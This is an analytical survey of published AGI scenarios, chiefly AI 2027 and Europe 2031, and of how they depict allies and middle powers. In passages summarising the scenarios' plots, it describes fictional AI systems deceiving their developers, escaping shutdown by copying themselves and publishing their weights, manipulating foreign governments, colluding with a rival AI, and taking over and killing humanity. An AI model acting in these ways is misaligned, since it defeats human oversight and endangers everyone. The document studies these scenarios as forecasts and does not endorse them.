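# How published AGI scenarios depict the fate of allies and non-leading states

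## What the scenarios are and how they are compared

Since 2023, forecasters, strategists, research institutes and governments have published detailed scenarios of how very capable artificial intelligence (AI) might change relations between states. In most of them one state pulls ahead, usually the United States, with China second. The scenarios focus mainly on the leader and its rival, and they differ widely on what happens to the more than 190 other countries, including close American allies.

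Nobody can observe these futures, so a scenario is evidence only of what its authors assume and find plausible. When two scenarios differ on what happens to Canada or Japan, they usually also differ on an earlier question, such as how fast AI improves or whether a lead in AI lasts.

### AGI and the growing lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions differ in their details. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. Other definitions depend on how quickly a system could progress to superhuman ability, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues,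 2025) acknowledges that there is no full agreement on what AGI is. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

Many authors expect automated AI research to lead from AGI to superintelligence. Once AI systems do most of the research, each generation helps build the next and capability rises rapidly. This is the intelligence explosion, an idea that *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* (pimpale) traces to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) expresses the effect as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, a developer makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help.

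A small lead might then grow. Suppose two developers advance at the same speed, six months apart, and crossing some threshold triples the pace of research. By the time the follower crosses it, the leader has added eighteen months' worth of ordinary progress. The gap in capability has tripled, although the follower is still only six months behind in calendar time. This growth need not continue forever. In an example from Kokotajlo and colleagues, a multiplier of 100 turns a yearly halving of training costs into a halving every 3.65 days, but the halvings stop after perhaps five to ten. A follower that keeps working can reach the same plateau, though whether its arrival still matters depends on what the leader did in the meantime.

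The most extreme possibility is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all other actors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014, and *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) quotes his phrase "complete world domination". The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, uses a narrower test, which is whether AI can undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance through much better missile defence or by hacking military sites. Britain and France, which each rely on a small nuclear arsenal of their own, could lose their deterrent to such AI.

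Sytsma, who works at RAND, describes two economic feedback loops that could also lead to dominance, without an intelligence explosion. In the first, wide use of AI yields experience and data that improve the AI, which encourages wider use. In the second, income from AI pays for chips and data centres faster than a rival can match. If these loops prevail, the early lead becomes what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage, a lasting and self-reinforcing dominance.

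History gives some reason to doubt that a lead in AI would keep growing. Britain's monopoly in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both eroded as others imitated them and the technology spread, as Sytsma acknowledges in a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical analogy to argue instead that even gradual progress could produce a decisive lead, but later added a note admitting a big mistake in the argument. The growing lead is best treated as a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism. It matters to countries outside the race because they can wait and then buy or copy the technology if leads erode, but waiting is about the worst thing they can do if leads compound.

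### Who counts as a middle power

A "non-leading state" is any country except the US and China, whether or not it is allied with either. Most of the literature is about middle powers, which are non-leading states with substantial wealth, technology or influence, such as the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and Germany.

There is still no agreed definition or list of middle powers. The Spanish Institute for Strategic Studies (2026) cites this conclusion from Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, who finds the concept as early as the sixteenth century, in the work of the diplomat Giovanni Botero. Some scholars would abandon the term. Robertson and Carr argue that it carries assumptions from the mid-twentieth century, when middle powers supposedly looked outward, worked through multilateral bodies and behaved as good citizens, and that it applies less and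 less to the real world. *Rethinking middle powers as a category of practice* treats the term as a label that helps states anxious about their status set themselves apart.

The label "middle powers" has also become a political programme. At Davos in January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to unite. *Beyond the Carney Moment* (Oxford Political Review, 2026) says he turned the term from a description into a doctrine. In July Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, objected that these countries have no coherent basis for alignment. The German Marshall Fund's collection *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* opens with his remark.

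*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no developer of frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time) but has a market, regional influence or regulatory activity that gives it some leverage over how companies deploy such models. Writers on AI often use "middle powers" to mean the most advanced economies outside the US and China. Schwab and colleagues think wealth is the wrong criterion because it leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers. France and Canada are boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though their models fall below the frontier on estimated computing power.

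The choice of countries affects the advice. Forethought, a research group, has in mind liberal democracies with influence over AI and names the UK, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* includes India and Canada but not Taiwan. Most states appear on neither list. A strategy that depends on controlling the chip supply chain suits Taiwan, or the Netherlands with its lithography industry, but does little for Canada.

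### From RAND's 2023 paper to the scenarios of 2026

In *AI and Geopolitics* (November 2023), Pavel, Ke and colleagues considered how AI might affect the rise and fall of nations. They sketched four futures that differ in who controls the technology, and asked technologists, policymakers and scholars to critique them.

Other countries barely appear in the scenario where American companies stay in charge with little regulation. If the US government takes over, it and "select partners" (the UK is the example given) hold a monopoly over AI computing resources, data centres, advanced algorithms and talent. Other governments then start their own programmes for fear of being left behind, and the economies of countries that cannot keep up suffer. In a third scenario, a surprise Chinese breakthrough alarms the US government, but the scenario does not explore what it means for countries such as Japan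 or Germany. Other countries have a large role only in the remaining scenario, where many governments fund a public-private consortium that tests systems and develops joint solutions.

That treatment is thin, but the split between chosen partners and everyone else was there from the start. Pavel and colleagues also concluded that AI has no obvious inputs for a government to control, because data and computing power are widely available. If that were right, the monopoly in their takeover scenario could hardly last, and being a select partner would be worth little. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the British Government Office for Science instead expects frontier AI to remain highly concentrated in a few companies. RAND's experts also agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, a finding that has held up poorly. The Government Office for Science credits the Chinese firm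 DeepSeek, and China's later lead in open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), with ending America's uncontested leadership.

Longer works followed. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, appeared in the spring of 2025, at about the same time as *AI 2027*. RAND's second paper on the rise and fall of nations and the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) came out in July 2025. RAND began to publish reports on its AGI exercises that October and released Sytsma's model in February 2026. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2026) and the new British government scenarios appeared in June 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* followed on 9 July, with a preview in Axios' *First look* (2026).

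### Five kinds of document

These works look alike, and readers often quote them as though they were all predictions. Only some are.

In a forecast, authors describe what they expect to happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal is "predictive accuracy". They wrote their story one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The great merit of a forecast is that events can prove it wrong. However, it is weaker evidence about third countries than it looks, because the reader cannot tell why a country is missing. An author who follows one company and two governments month by month may leave out Japan because they think it would not matter, or because the story had no room for it.

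A recommendation describes what its authors want to happen. The AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, describes *AI 2040* as what should happen, not what will. Most strategy essays and draft agreements are also recommendations. The role that such a plan gives to Germany or India shows what the planners think a workable or decent settlement requires. It is not evidence that Washington would offer that role or that either country would accept it.

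*Europe 2031* is hard to classify as either a forecast or a recommendation. Juijn and colleagues consider the kind of future it describes plausible enough to take very seriously, though they do not mean the storyline as a prediction. The scenario is deliberately bleak because it is a warning, which they hope will spur Europe into action. One critic, frederike, objects in the title of a piece called *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*.

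Foresight sets present several futures together so that officials can test policies against them. For its original set, the Government Office for Science started from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which give 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, kept 13, and had experts vote for the final five. The Centre for Future Generations started from nine yes-or-no parameters, which give 512 combinations, and discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The share of scenarios that end a certain way is not the probability of that ending, so three futures out of five going badly for Europe does not mean a 60 per cent chance of a bad outcome. The Government Office for Science declines to estimate likelihoods, and RAND deliberately favoured high-impact futures over probable ones in its 2025 report.

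What readers can learn about other countries from a set of scenarios also depends on which factors its builders chose to vary. The Centre's nine parameters include the size of the American lead over China and the rivalry between the two governments, while other countries appear mainly as possible signatories of a safety agreement. The British scenarios leave out any policy response by the UK government so that departments can test their own ideas against them. They therefore show what could happen to Britain if its government took no new action.

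An exercise produces a record of what its participants did. In RAND's Day After AGI series, ten to sixteen people spend two hours on a crisis, often playing senior American officials who must advise the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, across six runs of one such crisis, participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This is useful evidence about how Americans with relevant experience might reason, but poor evidence about allies, since no participant has the job of refusing or bargaining on their behalf. Analytic games need players who mirror the real decision-makers, according to PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution. *AI National Security Scenarios*, an exercise co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025,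 was unusual in taking a middle power's perspective. Even a game with the right players cannot prove a theory, according to RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), because there are too many variables and real life tends to unfold in ways that experts thought unlikely.

A causal model works out what follows from stated premises. Sytsma's model has a leader and a follower, with gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware, and simulations vary the assumptions thousands of times. The method's strength is that it can separate premises that people tend to run together. For example, an intelligence explosion in this model is sufficient but not necessary for lasting dominance. But the model is simple. It has only two blocs, and Sytsma warns that it traces income, not military or geopolitical power, and omits third parties and alliances. Anyone applying it to Japan must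 first decide which bloc Japan belongs to, which is often in dispute.

### Six outcomes for a non-leading state

The fates that the scenarios depict fall into six groups. A case stays in a row of the table if the answer to that row's question is "yes" and otherwise moves down to the next row.

| Outcome | What the state has | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A share in decisions | A binding say over how the leader builds or uses its most capable AI | Can the state block a decision that the leader wants? |
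| Protection and access without a vote | A lasting promise of defence and AI supply, on the leader's terms | Would the leader break a commitment by cutting the supply? |
| Rationed access | AI in amounts, and at a price, that the leader can change at will | Does the state's own government still make its main security choices? |
| Protectorate | A government of its own, with security and main strategic choices in stronger hands | Does a stronger state still take responsibility for its defence? |
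| Irrelevance | Formal independence, and little that the leader needs | Does the leading state itself escape disaster? |
| Shared catastrophe | The same ruin as the leader, through war or loss of control over AI | |

The questions compare only adjacent rows. A country that the leader ignores counts as irrelevant even though its government still makes its own choices, and a catastrophe overrides any earlier outcome, including a vote. The rows do not run strictly from good to bad, because a protectorate could be rich and an irrelevant country might be left in peace.

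In RAND's 2023 takeover scenario, the UK shares in the American monopoly as a select partner. Pavel and colleagues do not specify whether the UK could veto anything, so it might have a share in decisions or only protection and access. Forethought suggests the US could perhaps produce 99 per cent of world output and expects middle powers "by default" to be "left in the dust", which counts as irrelevance. In the bleak ending of *AI 2027*, humanity does not survive, according to Semafor's summary, which counts as a shared catastrophe.

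One scenario may pass through several outcomes. In *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, Schaefer (2026) recounts a scene from *Europe 2031* in which the American vice president demands control of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, and threatens to cut Europe off from American computing power if refused. This scene depicts rationed access, but by 2031 Europe's remaining choices are to become an American protectorate, turn to China or fade into irrelevance. The scenario's classification therefore depends on the year.

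## AI 2027 and other forecasts told from the leading state

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on safety at OpenAI. He wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a top competitive forecaster. They invented two companies to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain, an American company, leads the field, and DeepCent, a Chinese company, is trying to catch up. Most of the story takes place inside OpenBrain, where each AI system, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, speeds up the research that produces the next.

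By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company. A whistleblower tells the New York Times in October, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the system. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which the committee votes six to four to continue, and a "slowdown" ending, in which it votes six to four to slow down and reassess. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation, then looked for a more hopeful path from the same starting point.

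Other countries appear only in occasional sentences, and no scene is set in any of their capitals. Read in order, those sentences still give a fairly clear account of what the authors expect to happen to these countries.

### How allies fare in 2027

In AI 2027, OpenBrain limits full knowledge of Agent-2 to about 200 of its own researchers and 50 American officials in January 2027. Chinese spies have infiltrated this group, but it includes no representatives of American allies. The Chinese government therefore knows more about the world's most powerful AI than the British government does.

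In AI 2027, America's allies are "out of the loop" by May. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them. But the company interprets "deployment" as release to outside customers, and Agent-3 works only inside OpenBrain, so the promise does not cover it. The European Union is just as far behind, because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there. New security rules also push some non-American employees out of the project.

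This counts as rationed access. Britain still runs its own defence and can buy OpenBrain's products, but OpenBrain decides how old those products are. In May it sells versions of Agent-1 while running Agent-3 internally. A voluntary agreement with a badly chosen trigger is enough to cause this, even if every government acts in good faith.

In AI 2027, Washington begins sharing more with its Five Eyes allies (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the US) in August, to build goodwill in case of a conflict. It gives them useful information and limited online access to some isolated copies of Agent-3. The US can still cut this support at any time, and it is soon outdated. American research runs at about 25 times its unassisted speed in August, and a month later Agent-4, which the allies do not have, raises that to about 50 times. Japan, Germany, France and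 South Korea are outside the Five Eyes and receive neither the information nor the access.

In October the allies learn from the leak that Washington had "carefully placated" them with obsolete models. European leaders accuse the US of creating a rogue AGI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. This coalition includes several nuclear powers, but it drops out of the story after one sentence, and *AI 2027* does not explain why it achieves nothing. None of the governments threatens sanctions or withholds anything that American companies need. In the race ending the committee carries on regardless. In the slowdown ending it changes course because of public pressure and its own members' fear of the AI, and the summits play no stated part. The allies now know their position, but it has not changed since May.

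In AI 2027, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC still supplies more than 80 per cent of American AI chips in August 2027. This should give Taiwan more leverage than any other non-leading state, but the scenario depicts it only as a place that China might blockade or invade, and its government makes no decisions.

### The missing fifth of the world's computing power

AI 2027 depicts American companies holding 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, including OpenBrain's 20 per cent, and China holding 10 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent must belong to the rest of the world. That share is as large as OpenBrain's and twice as large as China's, but it plays no part in the plot.

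Other countries' fifth of the world's computing power is worth less because it is scattered, and the American figures give a rough idea of how much less. In the slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry, to move rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. He can gather only 50 of the 70 percentage points held in the United States, because the rest sits in small clusters, runs critical applications or is too hard to secure. If other countries could pool the same proportion of theirs, they would have about 14 per cent of the world total, still more than all of China's. However, they have no common president or law to bring this about.

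The owners of the remaining 20 per cent of the world's computing power could also affect the outcome by joining a side. After the American consolidation, OpenBrain has five times China's computing power, and *AI 2027* credits this advantage with restoring OpenBrain's lead in early 2028. If the remaining 20 per cent worked for DeepCent, the ratio would fall from 50 against 10 to 50 against 30, which is less than two to one. Such an alliance is unlikely, since many of the owners would presumably be American allies. An independent effort would also need more than chips. DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain partly because it stole Agent-2, and a European or Asian latecomer would start without a comparable model. Still, the American victory depends on a fifth of the world's computing power staying out of the contest, which *AI 2027* assumes without argument.

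### The slowdown ending

OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown, and in December 2027 diplomats consider what to do about China. They discuss a pause, a merged international research project and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Either of the last two might have given other countries a formal role. The US and Chinese governments don't trust each other enough to adopt any of these proposals. The US instead tightens its export restrictions and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant controls, including location tracking.

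In AI 2027, the US and China both announce special economic zones in February 2028 for building up a robot economy, and OpenBrain begins to buy American car factories and convert them to make robots. Russia, far behind in AI, hints at "strategic countermeasures" but never takes any. Some European leaders call for an independent AI effort, but their capabilities "continue to be insufficient". The Middle East, Africa and South America watch uneasily and recognise their "growing irrelevance in global affairs", which makes their fate easy to classify. Europe has more money, but its plan fails and it is heading for the same outcome.

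A month later, the committee that controls the American AI has to decide whose interests the system should serve, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans. It mostly avoids answering the second question, which may be the most important one in the story for the roughly 95 per cent of humanity who are not American. By then the committee has between ten and twenty members, half of them technology executives and half American officials, including the president.

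In July 2028 the American and Chinese superintelligences negotiate directly. The Chinese system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and is willing to betray China. The two systems divide the property rights to outer space, with most going to the American side. No other government takes part in the bargain or hears of it. The American system expects its masters to fill the universe with colonies of "Americans and their allies", so allies still stand to benefit, although nobody has promised that they will.

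In this scenario, basic incomes and foreign aid have ended poverty by 2029, even in developing countries. Around 2030, the AIs on both sides secretly arrange a bloodless, drone-assisted coup that brings elections to China, and similar events follow in other countries. States then join a highly federal world government with United Nations branding and "obvious US control".

The federation in AI 2027 is a protectorate. Its members keep their own governments, but they cannot block what the US wants and no longer make their main security choices. They are rich, but their security depends on who controls the US. AI 2027 treats two outcomes as plausible: the committee might surrender its power to Congress, and then perhaps to the public, or it might keep that power indefinitely. It argues that a larger group is likely to include more people who care about outsiders. Kenyans and Danes would have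 to hope this is true, because the arrangement gives them no vote over the AI.

### The race ending

If the committee carries on, Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company. In November 2027, China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the US president refuses because America is winning. By 2029, both countries have filled special economic zones with robot factories and built many new weapons, while the rest of the world has no influence on events and "watches the buildup in horror".

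The AIs then negotiate peace. Their human governments agree to replace both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want America and China to flourish "along with everyone else" but actually serves the two AIs. For a few months the change seems wonderful everywhere, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. When the existing zones run out of room, new ones open around the world. Foreign governments have the land that the robot economy needs, and they are easy to persuade because early investors have become so rich. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities, killing nearly everyone within hours, and drones find the survivors.

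The outcome is equally catastrophic for every country, from Five Eyes members to those that never received anything. Bargaining over access and guarantees matters only if some human government stays in control of the AI.

In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project concludes that a race to superintelligence ends in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". By default the leader gains a decisive advantage, so others must stop it by agreement, fight or submit. Most non-leading states would have no hope of winning such a war, and in both endings other parties make the deal without consulting them, so they can only submit.

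### How firmly the authors hold it

Neither ending of *AI 2027* is a recommendation. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think slowing down is the better choice at the fork, but they do not endorse much of what follows, and they left their own proposals to later work, including *AI 2040*. The world government under American control is therefore a guess about where events might lead if humans keep control.

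The date is also less firm than the title suggests. At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explained that 2027 had been the group's modal (single most likely) year for superhuman AI when it published the first scenario. Its median, the year by which it thought the event as likely as not, was later. The group still regarded 2027 as a top possibility. It also argued that much the same events would follow if the story began in 2030 or 2035, because the plot depends more on how fast AI improves once it automates research than on when that automation begins.

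The speed of AI progress is probably the assumption in *AI 2027* that matters most for other countries. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything within about a year. *AI 2027* says the change could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At the fast end it would take about ten weeks, barely enough time to organise a summit. At the slow end it would take five years. The European effort, whose failure the scenario covers in one sentence, could build data centres and train models in that time, so the scenario would need a better explanation for why it fails.

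### "Background extras"

A reviewer in Inference Magazine criticizes *AI 2027* for casting every nation except the US and China as "background extras". The reviewer calls this "a Bay Area bubble view" and says other countries will not be so irrelevant.

The best argument for this is financial. The reviewer thinks that real companies will have to sell their best systems to pay for research, so foreign governments will have a fair idea of what AI can do. OpenBrain can keep its allies ignorant only because it keeps its best AI to itself. In the scenario, AI companies devote 80 to 87 per cent of their computing power to research in 2027 and the rest to customers, while the leading company earns revenue of about 120 billion dollars, a level OpenAI expected to reach only in 2029. If the reviewer is right, the allies' exclusion in May 2027 and the shock in October would both be much milder.

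The reviewer's second argument is weaker. It holds that great powers would probably avoid such dangerous secrecy because countries that knew they were in the dark would feel threatened. But a destabilising policy can still attract a government that thinks it is about to win, which is the mood the scenario describes. The reviewer finds that mood unrealistic too, arguing that leaders would have to consider new AI weapons alongside existing nuclear deterrence, and that responsible leaders would fear a collapse of deterrence too much to be jubilant about it.

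The criticism rests on a disagreement about how much AI would speed up AI research. In the scenario, AI that can do all of a company's coding makes the company's progress on algorithms four times as fast. The reviewer puts the gain between 20 per cent and a factor of three, because researchers would still have to wait for large experiments to run, and admits that this makes it hard to comment directly on the geopolitics. The criticism therefore shows that the fate of allies in the scenario depends on contested premises about AI research, but not that allies would matter if those premises were true.

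The later scenario from the AI Futures Project comes somewhat closer to the reviewer's view. Its main author expects that companies in a close race would also rush products to market to raise capital, so powerful AI would reach outsiders sooner. The scenario also gives other countries a much larger role.

### A second supplier changes the offer

The new scenario gives OpenBrain two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only a month behind it. Agent-4 no longer submits quietly when humans decide to shut it down, as it did in the original slowdown ending; Kokotajlo now regards that submission as a flaw. The scenario also makes the American government somewhat more competent and AI alignment slightly easier.

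In this version the American government shuts down Agent-4 in October 2027, but copies escape. On 5 November the AI publishes its own weights, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. It then writes to leaders in several dozen countries, telling them that America wants hegemony and will reduce them to client states, whereas Agent-4 can put them on a level footing. The message is self-serving, and the AI privately hopes to gain influence over their armed forces, but governments that feared abandonment now have an alternative to American AI.

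Washington responds by threatening any state that harbours Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. It offers states that reject Agent-4 a share of a Sovereign Compute Fund, made up of 15 per cent of America's AI computing power, and access to the strongest version of Elara-3, an American model that turns out to be trustworthy. In return, they must let American auditors inspect their large data centres. The US also opens its own to foreign inspectors.

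If America still holds 70 per cent of the world's computing power, as in *AI 2027*, the fund would be about 10.5 per cent of the world total, slightly more than China's share in that story. Thirty countries splitting it evenly would get about a third of one per cent each. The offer gives recipients a large but rationed amount of access, and a footnote adds that it does not guarantee access to later, more capable models.

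The closest allies get better terms, with seats and limited votes on the committee that oversees American AI. These allies are the other four Five Eyes countries, Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel. The Americans decide most day-to-day questions alone, but the allies vote on specified high-stakes decisions, including anything that might give the US a decisive strategic advantage. All nine accept quickly.

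The allied vote gives the nine a real share in decisions only if they can use it to block something the US wants. The AI Futures Project does not give the size of the vote, and the plot never shows anyone using it. In December, Agent-4 and its Chinese partner offer peace in exchange for three quarters of outer space. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts. Despite the stakes, nobody consults the nine, and the government keeps the plan secret from all but its own highest levels. The story suggests that the allies have protection and access but no real say in decisions.

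More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the American terms. They object that a share of the fund would leave them dependent on the US, and they cautiously start using Agent-4. As tensions rise, many let it control drone and missile targeting. None of the six outcomes quite fits these countries, because they avoid depending on the US but come to depend on an AI with its own aims.

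On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Hosting American computing power evidently makes a country a target. Russia and China then threaten a nuclear response to further AI progress. The crisis ends in an arms control treaty between the US, China and the few other states with enough computing power to disrupt a pause. Owning chips finally gives those few states a part in the negotiations, although the AIs have already settled the most important terms.

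The long-run result is nearly the same as in the slowdown ending. Authoritarian governments fall, and countries become protectorates by joining a US-led world government. This surprised the author, who had tried an ending in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty in the interests of many nations but ran into various problems with it. The author does not know whether that reflects a lack of imagination or something about the world. The two scenarios therefore support their shared ending less than they seem to, particularly because the second borrowed Consensus-1 from the first.

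The middle of the story is more useful for thinking about allies, because America makes its best offer, including votes on US strategic decisions, within weeks of a rival supplier appearing. In *AI 2027* no such supplier exists, and the allies get an interface to isolated copies of last month's model. Commenting on the new scenario, Kokotajlo finds the sudden upheaval and the grand treaty that follows a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes the sequence seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He also thinks the US might have kept racing and won everything.

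### Laine's slower world

Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) also centres on American AI companies, but it gives other countries more options in its opening years. By 2026 China's government has chosen to keep DeepSeek's models open, partly so that the rest of the world will build on Chinese technology. The US also declines to restrict open models. Through 2027 open models are never more than a year behind the best private ones, so countries outside the race can choose between suppliers without anyone leaking a dangerous AI.

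India uses open models from Meta, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral to build products that might replace its exports of IT services, though a shortage of data centres and political complications slow it down. Singapore and Estonia are the first to try AI doctor's appointments at a meaningful scale. The European Union burdens its small AI industry with regulation, and some companies decline to offer services there. Yet the EU and British governments follow AI more closely than any others, thanks to the EU AI Office and the British safety institute. In *AI 2027*, the British institute is left uninformed because OpenBrain agreed to share models with it before deployment but defines "deployment" as external deployment only.

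The contrast comes largely from the pace of research. Laine has Anthropic build AI in 2028 that is superhuman at coding, mathematics and AI research, but costly experiments hold back further self-improvement, so no company suddenly gets far ahead of the rest of the world. The idea of rationed access fits these countries poorly, since neither a leader nor their own governments can withdraw a model that they have already downloaded. When South Korea bans personalised AI companions in 2027 and the EU makes users register them, the most devoted users switch to open models.

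## Scenarios written from Europe's side

*AI 2027* gives Europe's failure only a few sentences. *Europe 2031* covers much the same years from Brussels and tries to explain how Europe ends up with so little bargaining power. AI improves more slowly in this scenario. In November 2028, American companies make progress on algorithms twice as fast as humans would alone, while *AI 2027* has a far larger speed-up more than a year earlier. European governments therefore have several years to act, and at almost every stage they do something that seems sensible at the time.

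### A warning in the form of a novella

Europe 2031 lists seven authors on its *About* page (2026), including Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos of the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank; Judith Dada, a venture capitalist who advises the German government; and Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind. The writer Tom Chivers turned their scenario into a story. The group did most of the work in their free time and took no money from the AI industry. Europe 2031 was published on 11 June 2026, a week after the European Commission presented a package of measures on technological sovereignty. The group deliberately left out most other dangers of AI, arguing that Europe needs some power of its own before it can address them.

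The story's events up to June 2026 are real, apart from the private lives of two invented characters. Caroline Dubois works in the Commission's trade department, and her friend Christian Vogt runs a start-up in San Francisco. From August 2026 the story is speculation, with fictional companies: Atlas leads in the US, Helios in Europe and Zimo in China. Each chapter opens with figures for US and European AI computing power in gigawatts, taken from a separate forecast with stated assumptions. The votes, takeovers and threats are based only on the authors' judgement of how governments behave.

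An early version of the site described two branches, The Drift and The Fight, which split in April 2027. The published version has one storyline, which runs to March 2031, and an epilogue set in 2034. A trace of the split remains in the events of August 2026, when technical advisers urge the German chancellor, the French president and the head of the Commission to set aside the rules that slow down data centres. Political advisers warn that their governments might not survive the public reaction, and the leaders heed them. In the epilogue, Caroline tells an AI interviewer what Europe should have done instead, which nobody in the story tries.

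A critique on the National University of Singapore's AI site points out that scenarios make some futures vivid and leave others obscured. The loss of The Fight is a good example, because this second branch would have had to show how Washington responds to a Europe that builds.

### From favour to ultimatum

In the factual part of the story, access to the best AI becomes something granted as a favour. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos, which was extremely good at finding flaws in software, and shared it with a small group of mostly American companies so they could fix their products first. Britain's AI Security Institute could test it, but no other European body got access. When Anthropic proposed adding seventy organisations, some of them European, the White House objected, partly because more users would leave less capacity for the US government. In June an executive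 order gave the US government thirty days with powerful new models before their release and a say over which "trusted partners" could have them early. The order has no clause about allies. That same month, the US actually restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, which made the worry about access more credible.

The fictional part begins with France and Germany backing a regulation that would move all critical public-sector work to European cloud services and European AI by 2032. In June 2027 Zimo publishes an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, and criminals use it to lock hospitals, universities and regional governments out of their own systems. Organisations that switched early to European suppliers suffer most, because Helios is far behind Atlas in cyber defence. Customers of American companies do better, although they get the best defensive models two to six months after American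 users. The attacks ease once Washington and Beijing both restrict the release of advanced open-weight models. The restrictions also remove the open-weight alternative that kept European users supplied in Laine's *A History of the Future*.

In May 2028 Washington presses the Dutch company ASML to stop selling and servicing an older type of chip-making machine in China. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips, and it is already barred from selling those to China. The Commission backs the Dutch refusal, while several member states fear retaliation. The Dutch then approach Japan and South Korea, which also supply chip-making equipment and face the same pressure. Both depend on American military support, and neither will talk. Washington then threatens to punish ASML under a rule that covers any product made with American technology.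 Such penalties would also hurt the US, whose chips are made with ASML's machines, but the company cannot risk finding out whether the threat is a bluff, and the Netherlands gives in without getting anything in return.

The European economy grows by 1.6 per cent that year and the American one by 3.8 per cent, even though both use mostly the same models. In the scenario, the gap arises because American investors own the AI companies, American firms adopt AI faster, and European firms find it harder to reorganise around it. Europe is already falling behind before anyone cuts its supply.

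In the scenario, a new American rule sorts countries into three tiers in April 2029, when demand for AI far exceeds the computing power available to run it. The first tier has unlimited commercial access and contains the Five Eyes countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Russia, China and Iran are in the third tier and get no access. Most of Europe is in the second tier, a group of about a hundred countries that together may account for no more than 25 per cent of the use of frontier models. European customers already account for almost that much, so sharing the quota with some eighty other countries roughly halves their supply.

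The Commission spends four months investigating under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows trade retaliation, and finds that most of the available measures would hurt Europe. A tariff on American cloud services would raise the price of the AI that European firms are desperate to buy. Excluding American suppliers from public contracts would achieve little because the sovereignty regulation already excludes them. Limiting ASML's deliveries to chip factories in Arizona would hurt Washington most, but governments fear the response. The package fails to win the required majority because the Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the Baltic states vote against it and Italy abstains.

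This vote matters a great deal to the plot, but it would be harder to lose than the story suggests. The EU's normal rule for a qualified majority requires the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. The seven countries named in the story have only about 28 per cent of the population, so they could not block the package alone. Other governments must also have withheld their support, but the story does not identify them or give their reasons.

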